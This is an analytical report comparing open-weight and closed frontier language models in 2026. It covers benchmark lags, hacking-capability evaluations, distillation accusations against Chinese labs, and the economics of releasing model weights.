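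Lambert's instinct is that a consortium will fail, because training a model takes intense focus on one team's own needs and a consortium would have to serve many members who want different things. He still believes economic pressure will bring one about, though this is a prediction about demand more than about the quality of the result. A commenter on his essay argued that disputes over pooling intellectual property had sunk earlier attempts and that members would keep their best training ideas to themselves.

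Pooling also has a free-rider problem. If fifty companies split a $1 billion run, each pays $20 million, but a company that pays nothing can download the same weights on release day. Unless its share decides whether the run happens, a member is paying for influence and early access, which must be worth $20 million to it. A longer period of early access would make membership more attractive, but it would also delay everyone else's work on the model.

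## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Many people have compared open-weight models with closed ones, and their estimates of how far the open models trailed the frontier in 2026 range from two to ten months. Some of this spread comes from the choice of tests, and the rest comes from people using "gap" to mean several different quantities.

### Ways of measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the score difference, the number of points between the best closed model and the best open one on the same test on the same day. It is hard to interpret, and it can change even when the models stay the same, as happened when Artificial Analysis made its Intelligence Index harder in October.

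Most analysts therefore measure the gap in time, by looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka did this on 3 December 2026 with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that day with a score of 368.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| Points behind Fable 5.2 | 31 | 45 |
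| Date of weights release | 4 November | 1 December |
| First closed model to reach that score | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September | Claude Fable 5, on 9 June |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |

The lag at release is fixed, but the lag today grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in its first month. Lag at release shows how quickly a developer can follow the frontier, while lag today shows what a user gives up by choosing an open model now.

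Measuring lag only at release makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are, because a model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no better open model had appeared before K3.1 Pro, K3's lag would have grown to about 195 days by early November and averaged about 145 days over that period.

All of these lags are backward-looking, because they measure how much earlier a closed model reached an open model's level. A forward-looking lag measures how long an open model takes to match a given closed one. Buyers and governments mostly want the forward-looking kind, since they would like to know when they can download something as good as Fable 5.2. Nobody knows yet, because no open model has matched it. The average of past catch-ups tends to underestimate this lag, because it leaves out catch-ups still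 in progress, some of which will turn out to be long.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes like this borrow a method from school examinations called item response theory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, uses a simple version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

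p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. The curve is the same one used for chess Elo ratings, in different units. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were about 14 times as high.

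In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged the frontier by three months on average since January 2023 (3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months and called this slightly larger. But the new figure lies well inside the old interval, and the method had changed. The first report averaged the time open models took to reach each score level. The second averaged the lag over days, so it counted every day that the best open model fell further behind before a better one replaced it, which alone would raise the average.

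The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI re-estimates its index from many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of them. When it instead requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag rises from four months to six, which is a bigger difference than the change between the two reports.

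Epoch AI's lenient rule is reasonable because the scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). Still, the average score gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between those two OpenAI models. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so "four months" may understate how far the open models trailed.

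Sometimes the gap has closed. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the summer of 2024, and it stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka's method, which is also reasonable, puts the same Llama model level with GPT-4o and 71 days behind.

Mozilla reported the most recent reading of Epoch AI's index, a gap of five points, on 1 September 2026. That is smaller than the spring average of eight, but it probably excludes Fable 5.1, which came out the same day.

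### Public tests and private ones

People who train models can download the questions in a public benchmark but not those in a private one. The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found the smallest gap around January 2025 compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and counted the days from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open one did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Raschka gives the same figure for R1.

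By the spring of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both gaps had been growing since January 2025. The data have weaknesses. Many older scores came from the developers themselves, and an AI model made the first judgement about which comparisons were fair. Some of the private tests weren't fully private, and OpenAI had access to one, which could make closed models look better than they are.

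CAISI's evaluation has fewer of these problems because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and ran every model itself. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as models that were two months old, but CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results. V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles is an estimate from part of the test.

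| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

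The two software tests give the clearest comparison. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public test and 16 on the private one. We would expect the smaller public gap if DeepSeek had trained on the public test or very similar tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

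But the tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and V4 Pro did very badly on it. The mathematics test is also public, but it is now so easy that almost every strong model gets nearly full marks, which hides any gap. Private tests are often newer and harder, so difficulty probably explains some of the extra lag on them.

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, which is close to a comparison of closed and open models because most leading open models are Chinese. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, took CAISI's chart to mean that the gap was widening. CAISI itself said the American lead tended to be about eight months. GLM-5.2 then matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so the lag was smaller in June than in April.

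Even private tests may overstate how good open models are. Open and closed developers both train on tasks that a program can mark, because those are the easiest to use for training, and benchmark designers favour the same tasks. Closed labs also see what paying customers ask for. Clark suggested in Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong but generalise less well. SemiAnalysis ranks Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on its own tests, but its staff prefer Fable for daily work. It attributes this preference partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, which helps users but is not part of the weights.

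### Hosting faults and unreleased models

Bad hosting can make the lag look too long. People who run private tests don't want a developer to train on their questions, so they often use another company that runs the open weights and promises to keep no data. Some of these companies run the models with small faults that lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights, running them on rented chips, and first checking that it could reproduce some of the developer's own results. It still found lags of eight and six months, so poor hosting can't explain most of the private gap. Settings do affect scores, however, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

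Unreleased models have the opposite effect, because every estimate here counts from the day the public can use a closed model, and the lab may have had it for months by then. SemiAnalysis notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and estimates that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Adding 114 days to Ergo's 177 would put Amazon more than nine months behind. This overstates the difference, because open developers also take time to test and publish a model. The Mythos delay was about half as long as GPT-4's, so if these two cases are typical, the hidden part of the closed labs' lead has shrunk.

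### How long open models take to match a breakthrough

SemiAnalysis thinks no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because each test is useful only until models master it. It divides the history into three eras, each with its own tests, and measures the forward-looking lag in each, which is how long open developers took to match an early leading model from that era. It found that this lag halved from one era to the next.

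This report adds the last two columns below. SemiAnalysis reports how often the leading closed labs released models in each era, and dividing the catch-up time by the interval between releases gives the number of closed releases that fit into that time. The figure for the first era counts from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Days between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
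|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.6 |

Open developers are copying faster, but closed labs are also releasing faster, so open models trail by at least as many releases as they did in 2024. The release count is an imperfect measure too, because frequent releases may each be a smaller improvement. The halving of the time open developers take to catch up is based on three eras and depends on the starting point. The time halves with Opus 4.5 as the starting point, but falls only from 8.5 months to 6 with GPT-5.2.

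RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) reports similar results for individual benchmarks. Open models took 18 months to match GPT-4 on a broad test of knowledge, and no more than seven to match GPT-4o on any of the older tests. One matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified after one month, but this is weak evidence because V4 Pro did much better on that public software test than on CAISI's private one. RedMonk also warns that labs report most of these scores themselves and that models may have been trained on the questions. In RedMonk's data, R1 had the best score of any model, open or closed, on a set of hard science questions when it came out. A closed Gemini model overtook it a few months later, and open models took almost a year to catch up again.

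Mozilla used a different yardstick, the length of task that a model can finish. METR gives models jobs and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and for Claude Opus 4.6 this was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag means that they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

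2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

If closed models doubled every four months, the same lag would put them ahead by a factor of 2.1. When the whole field speeds up, the difference in ability can therefore grow even if the lag stays the same.

Mozilla estimates that open models are doubling in capability every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. But Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction of METR's, and two trends fitted to a small number of models can't support a forecast that precise. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its own technology chief called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

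### Hacking

Governments closely watch the lag in hacking ability because it is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a model that closed labs would restrict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

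The lower figure comes from the separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher one comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know how to hack the next computer or because it loses track of a long plan. Either way, the result fits Clark's suspicion that open models are weaker on long jobs.

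AISI's comparison points predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved sharply on earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates from about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would make a similar jump.

Kimi K3 trailed the best models in July on two tests of cyber capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the company attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best models did so on about 20.

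Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that it can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in open ones being seen as dangerous. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined hacking index. The two estimates are compatible because the first is about a kind of ability and the second compares scores. GLM-5.3 could have learned to build complete attacks but succeed less often than Mythos Preview.

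So the hacking lag shrank until mid-2026. Barry's figure is higher than AISI's for the separate tasks, but the two use different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the lag has grown since.

### A trend line that reached zero

In June 2026, a chart circulating on Twitter showed that open models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the points and extended it to zero lag, which it reached on the date in the title. Dborin, who co-founded the AI company Doubleword, joked that it was a good time to cash in your pension and move to a remote island.

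He then repeated the analysis on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, but they slipped a little on most of the other measures. For the average to stay flat, the lag on the other 17 measures must have grown by an average of about 0.8 months.

On 3 December, Raschka's comparison had the best open model 93 days behind. The forecast had failed, as Dborin expected it might. The index was part of the problem. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart with Epoch AI's index, and the steep fall at the end disappeared. It tentatively suggests that this is because the Intelligence Index averages scores without accounting for how hard each question is.

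If the lag falls by half a month every month, open developers are covering one and a half months of closed progress in each calendar month. A more basic problem with the straight line is that it assumes they can keep this up until they have nothing left to copy. The 11-month forecast based on Mozilla's doubling times has the same weakness.

### Price and usage

Open models are often much cheaper, so they can become popular without being more capable. On 1 September, Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one for a score three points lower, and 30% as much as Fable 5 for a score two points lower. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The saving shrinks when the closed model is also cheap. Depending on the test, V4 Pro ranged from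 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, which is about as capable. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, but OpenRouter's data cover only requests sent through it, and many customers buy directly from closed labs. Of about 1,400 developers in Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached finished products less often, by 12 percentage points. Developers who complained about open models mentioned computing costs, security and maintenance more often than poor performance.

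### Whether the lag is shrinking

| Measure | Latest lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best models at release | 64 days | No clear trend: 71 days in 2024, 130 in early 2025, 95 in July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 months | Steady, within the margin of error |
| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 4 to 6 months | Growing since January 2025 |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 8 to 10 months | Growing since January 2025 |
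| CAISI, American against Chinese models | 6 months in June 2026 | Unclear: about 8 months in April |
| Dborin, average of 18 measures | Just under 5 months | Steady |
| Dborin, coding only | 1 to 2 months | Shrinking |
| SemiAnalysis, time to match a breakthrough | 4.8 to 6 months | Shrinking, though not when counted in closed releases |
| Mozilla, length of task | 4.4 months | Shrinking, on a rough fit |
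| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | Shrinking until mid-2026 |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Only one estimate |

Most of the measures on which the lag is shrinking involve computer work, such as writing software, using a command line or breaking into a network. METR's tasks are also largely of this kind, as are most of the tests that SemiAnalysis chose for the latest era. Open developers do seem to be catching up on such work, although the private software tests suggest that they are further behind than the public scores imply. The lag on broad averages has barely changed.

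Open models still trail well behind in some abilities. In September 2026 they were about seven months behind on a test, listed by Epoch AI, of following furniture assembly from photographs. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on professional office work, which means judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and V4 Pro scored 41%. Mozilla took many of these comparisons from the developers, so they deserve the same caution as other public scores.

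The growing lag in the 17-benchmark analysis depends a good deal on its starting date, January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, only four months after the first closed reasoning model, so almost any later lag looks worse by comparison. Over the longer period since 2023, the average lag measured by Epoch AI has stayed near three or four months.

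## Who builds the leading open models, and what their progress rests on

Since 2023 the best open-weight models have usually been a few months behind the best closed ones, although the open models' developers have much less money. Advocates of openness would credit the community for this. If they are right, outsiders' work should appear in the top-ranked open models, or at least in the methods behind them.

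### The makers

Companies build all the leading open-weight models, and most of those companies are Chinese. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews ten releases from January and February 2026, of which eight came from Chinese companies and the other two from Arcee AI in the United States and Cohere in Canada. The table lists the main developers at the end of the year. One is Tencent, whose Hy4 Preview has 770 billion weights, according to Willison (September 2026).

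| Maker | Main business | Recent open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Selling access to its own models | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai (China) | Selling access to its own models | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Selling access to its own models, with backing from its founder's hedge fund | V4 Pro |
| Alibaba (China) | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.6 |
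| Tencent (China) | Games and social media | Hy4 Preview |
| Amazon (US) | Online shopping and cloud computing | Ergo |
| Meta (US) | Advertising | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open |
| Nvidia (US) | Chips | Nemotron series |

These companies work in private until release, and sometimes for a short time afterward. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro when, as Willison noted, it had only promised to publish the weights. Until it published them, it was in the same position as a closed lab.

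Outside developers start working with a model once its weights are released. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists vLLM, llama.cpp and several other shared programs that could run the model on the day it came out. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka was impressed by BTL-3, a LoRA update that makes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model better at coding tasks. This work is useful, but BTL-3 improves a mid-sized model for one purpose, and nobody has pointed to a leading model that descends from an outsider's fine-tuned copy, so most of the progress among leading models must come from something else.

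### How DeepSeek made R1

The simplest explanation is that the companies are good at research, and DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented example. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview showed that a model could do much better on hard problems by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method, so DeepSeek had to develop its own method, which it published with R1.

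DeepSeek started from V3, a large model it had pretrained itself. It put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. It then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming problems. As DAPO would later do, the training software compared a group of answers to the same problem, giving each one a score based on its reward r:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

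Training raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers it for those with a negative A. If the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones earn a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody shows the model how to reason. During this stage its score on a hard school mathematics exam rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own work.

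The first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched languages mid-answer. For R1 itself, DeepSeek:

1. fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable worked solutions;
2. ran the reinforcement learning again;
3. used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 training examples;
4. fine-tuned V3 afresh on those examples;
5. finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek later put the cost of everything after V3 at about $294,000.

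DeepSeek developed the central ideas itself. It published the group comparison in February 2024, in a paper on a smaller mathematics model, and outsiders rebuilt the method only after R1 came out. On SemiAnalysis's combined tests, R1 trailed the best closed reasoning model by 12.1 points, about a third of Llama 2's gap in the previous era.

But DeepSeek had an advantage that every follower has. OpenAI had already shown that long reasoning was worth pursuing, so DeepSeek did not have to risk spending a year on an idea that might fail. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek told a reviewer of the R1 paper, which Nature published that September, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though V3's web data contained text written by OpenAI's models. R1 is therefore good evidence that an open developer can invent, but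 weaker evidence that it could have done so without a leader to follow.

### Ideas that travel between labs

Chinese developers also borrow from one another, and much of what they borrow concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so a million-token text needs about 500 billion comparisons in each layer. DeepSeek designed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about each token, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. Moonshot designed Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text.

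Kimi K3 had 69 attention layers with Moonshot's design and 24 with a version of DeepSeek's compressed attention. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 and uses DeepSeek's sparse design in the other 24. About a quarter of the attention layers in K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the world, therefore use a competitor's invention. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's design with both of DeepSeek's.

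Lambert thinks this deliberate sharing benefits Chinese labs immensely. Silicon Valley engineers also trade secrets, he says, but by chatting with friends after work. Open publication lets a whole group of labs settle on a good design quickly. He thinks China is the most likely place for a discovery that would decide who wins, but admits that the difference may not matter.

This borrowing is the closest thing to community iteration at the top of the rankings. Labs improve a shared stock of methods and build on each other's results, and they can combine contributions because each lab can test a published design in its own training runs. But the community consists of perhaps a dozen companies with thousands of chips each. They mostly share papers and code, which any of them could publish while keeping its weights private. American closed labs can read the papers too. The sharing could still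 help open developers gain ground if it saves them from repeating each other's experiments, as Delangue argued, but nobody has measured how much of K3.1 Pro's ability comes from borrowed designs.

### The distillation accusations

American companies and officials have a less flattering explanation, which is that Chinese labs distil American models. They made a series of accusations in 2026, some with figures:

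| Accused | Accuser and date | Exchanges with the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June | Nearly 29 million |
| Moonshot AI | White House science adviser, July | No figure |
| Moonshot AI | OpenAI, September | No figure |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says the three labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Constantin (2026) reports the Alibaba figure, which covers another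 25,000 accounts from April to June, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Ruberry (2026) reports OpenAI's accusation in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

In July, Moonshot was accused of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. This is only a fair argument, because Fable 5 had also been on sale briefly from 9 June, and a lab can add distilled examples late in post-training without starting the model again. The release dates also have no bearing on the February accusation, which was about earlier Claude models.

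Other critics questioned whether distillation is wrong. Shen reports AI experts as saying that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a former head of a Chinese industry research institute accuses Anthropic of trying to stop others from advancing the way it did. Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, which said that Alibaba had not answered its request for comment. None of this settles whether the labs did it. Anthropic has more access to the evidence than anyone else, but it also has reasons to emphasise what it found, since it sells closed models and used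 the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

If the figures are right, distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it could matter a great deal in post-training. At an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek's 150,000 to 0.3 billion. DeepSeek V3 trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so even MiniMax's total would be less than 0.2% of a pretraining set. Post-training can use far less data, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples.

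Lambert questioned how much copying still matters now that models learn more from their own attempts. Anthropic's account suggests that distillers have adapted. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which would let DeepSeek use the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Labs can also ask a strong model to write thousands of new tasks for another model to attempt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently valued the newest model's answers.

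A model trained only to copy others would struggle to beat them, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one test of command-line work. Artzi notes that some researchers doubt the timeline in the accusations or how well distillation works, while others find evidence of it. Most likely, several labs did distil from Claude, and this shortened the lag by an unknown amount. Anthropic is now trying to detect the practice and make its models' answers less useful for it. If it succeeds and the lag grows while other things stay the same, that would be better evidence of distillation's effect than any of the accusations.

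### Money and test scores

Lambert is himself surprised that open models are so close. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation from early 2026 with the policy writer Dean Ball, he guessed that the three leading American labs spend about ten times as much as the Chinese labs and asked why this bought only a slightly better model. One answer he has suggested is diminishing returns. If a model's score rises with the logarithm of the computing power C used to train it,

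score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

then spending ten times as much adds only b points, whether the starting point is $10 million or $1 billion.

This can explain why the gap looks small in points. It does a poor job of explaining why it is short in time. Suppose both sides use equally good methods and closed labs train with ten times as much computation. An open developer would match today's closed model once its own training runs had grown tenfold. Computation for notable models grows about 4.3-fold a year, so this would take

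ln(10) / ln(4.3) = 1.58 years

or 19 months. The measured lags run from about two to ten months. Diminishing returns don't affect this calculation, because they slow the leader as much as the follower. With the hundredfold difference in computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the predicted lag would be more than three years.

Open developers must therefore be getting more out of each operation than the closed labs did when they reached the same level. Better designs, copying closed models' answers, and skipping the closed labs' failed experiments, as any follower can, would all have that effect. The closed labs' extra spending may also buy less training than it seems to, because they spend heavily on serving customers.

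Training for the tests makes open models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Lambert complains that nearly three quarters of SWE-Bench, a programming test, comes from a single project, Django, and that users accused Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 of being tuned to benchmarks. He thinks the leading American labs have a better idea of which abilities matter. The longer lags on private tests support him. But even those tests put open models within ten months of the frontier, much closer than the gap in spending would predict. Heavy use on OpenRouter suggests that people also choose these models for real work.

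### Perpetual catch-up

Lambert explains the pattern as "perpetual catch-up". Every four to six months a new open model convinces people that the gap is about to close, and then closed labs release something better. In February 2026 he put the gap at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months. Open models make existing tasks very cheap, while the best closed models keep making possible new, more valuable tasks that customers will pay for.

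He expected coding to be the exception, because there is so much public code to learn from and programs can check the answers, and Dborin's figures later supported this. The overall range he gave looks slightly pessimistic for late 2026, since most estimates now fall between three and seven months, though it looks about right on the private tests.

Lambert thinks open models matter most through slower channels, such as the research done on them. When Llama was the best open model, researchers in America and China ran their experiments on it, and their findings influenced later models even when nobody announced the connection. Researchers now mostly use Qwen. Community research on open models could speed up the whole field this way, including closed labs.

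Ball was more pessimistic and thought the American labs would pull away over the following five years, because computing power, data and the use of their own models for research all compound. He also argued that with new technologies, companies that build every part themselves tend to do best at first, and suppliers of separate parts can win later, once products are good enough. Lambert agreed that the gap would widen. So far the broad measures for 2026 show a steady lag, but Ball's forecast was for five years.

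The strongest opposing view comes from SemiAnalysis, which describes a cycle in which a closed lab makes a breakthrough, competitors work out how it was done, and the lead disappears. Its analysts write that open developers have taken about half as long to catch up each time. Another halving would cut the delay to two or three months. If open developers keep catching up faster, the gap will eventually be too small for most customers to notice.

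One economic argument is that open models could catch up because the leaders slow down. Closed labs depend on income from their current model to train the next one. If a free model is almost as good, customers may leave, and the labs then can't pay for their lead. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned that cheap Chinese models could turn America's best ones into expensive niche products. After Kimi K3 appeared, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described open models as the economic Achilles heel of the closed labs. It quoted Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist".

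Revenue has not yet shifted to open models. Mozilla estimated that they handle about a third of AI usage but earn only 4% of the revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic added over $65 billion in annual revenue in a little over a year from May 2025, while open models were improving fast. If the closed labs did run short of money, the open-model developers who follow their advances would also have fewer advances to follow.

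Neither side of this argument gives outside contributors much of a role. Lambert describes researchers supplying ideas to everyone, and SemiAnalysis describes rival labs copying breakthroughs, but in both accounts companies train the models.

### Why companies give weights away

The supply of open models then depends on why companies publish them. One reason is to make something else sell better. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Nvidia's chips are a complement to AI models, so free models help its business. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits when many modest companies train models, because none of them would be strong enough to design its own chips. Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers that customers can use to run open models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it gives up less than OpenAI does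 by releasing a model, and a free alternative limits what OpenAI can charge.

Lambert doubts that this can last, since nobody has ever given away a complement that costs anything like a trillion dollars to make. The complement explanation fits startups such as Moonshot and Z.ai least well, because they sell the model itself. For them, publishing the weights is partly advertising, and it also reassures foreign customers, who can run the model on their own machines instead of sending data to China. Ball thinks American closed models face a similar problem, because foreign governments worry that a US president could order them switched off. But the low prices that make open models attractive bring in little money. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold, the first such increase by an open developer that Mozilla recorded.

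Recruitment is another reason to publish. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company loses little by publishing and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He called publishing more of a cultural act than a commercial one.

National policy may matter most in China. Artzi suspects that the state supports the open labs as it has supported other young industries, though he stresses that outsiders can't tell how independent the labs are. If he is right, state support could let Chinese labs keep publishing for years without making a profit from it.

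### An estimate of what openness is worth

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to quantify these motives. In their analysis, a company first chooses how open to make its model, and other developers then choose which model to build on. The company uses those developers' fine-tuning data, bug reports and usage patterns to improve its next model. Jamison and Yu contrast this with Linux, where outsiders improve the code directly.

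They fitted the model to monthly Hugging Face data on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six points, including its licence and how much its maker disclosed about its data. Quality was a benchmark score between 0 and 1. Leaving out differences between companies, they estimated

next quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × developers + 0.034 × ln(number of weights)

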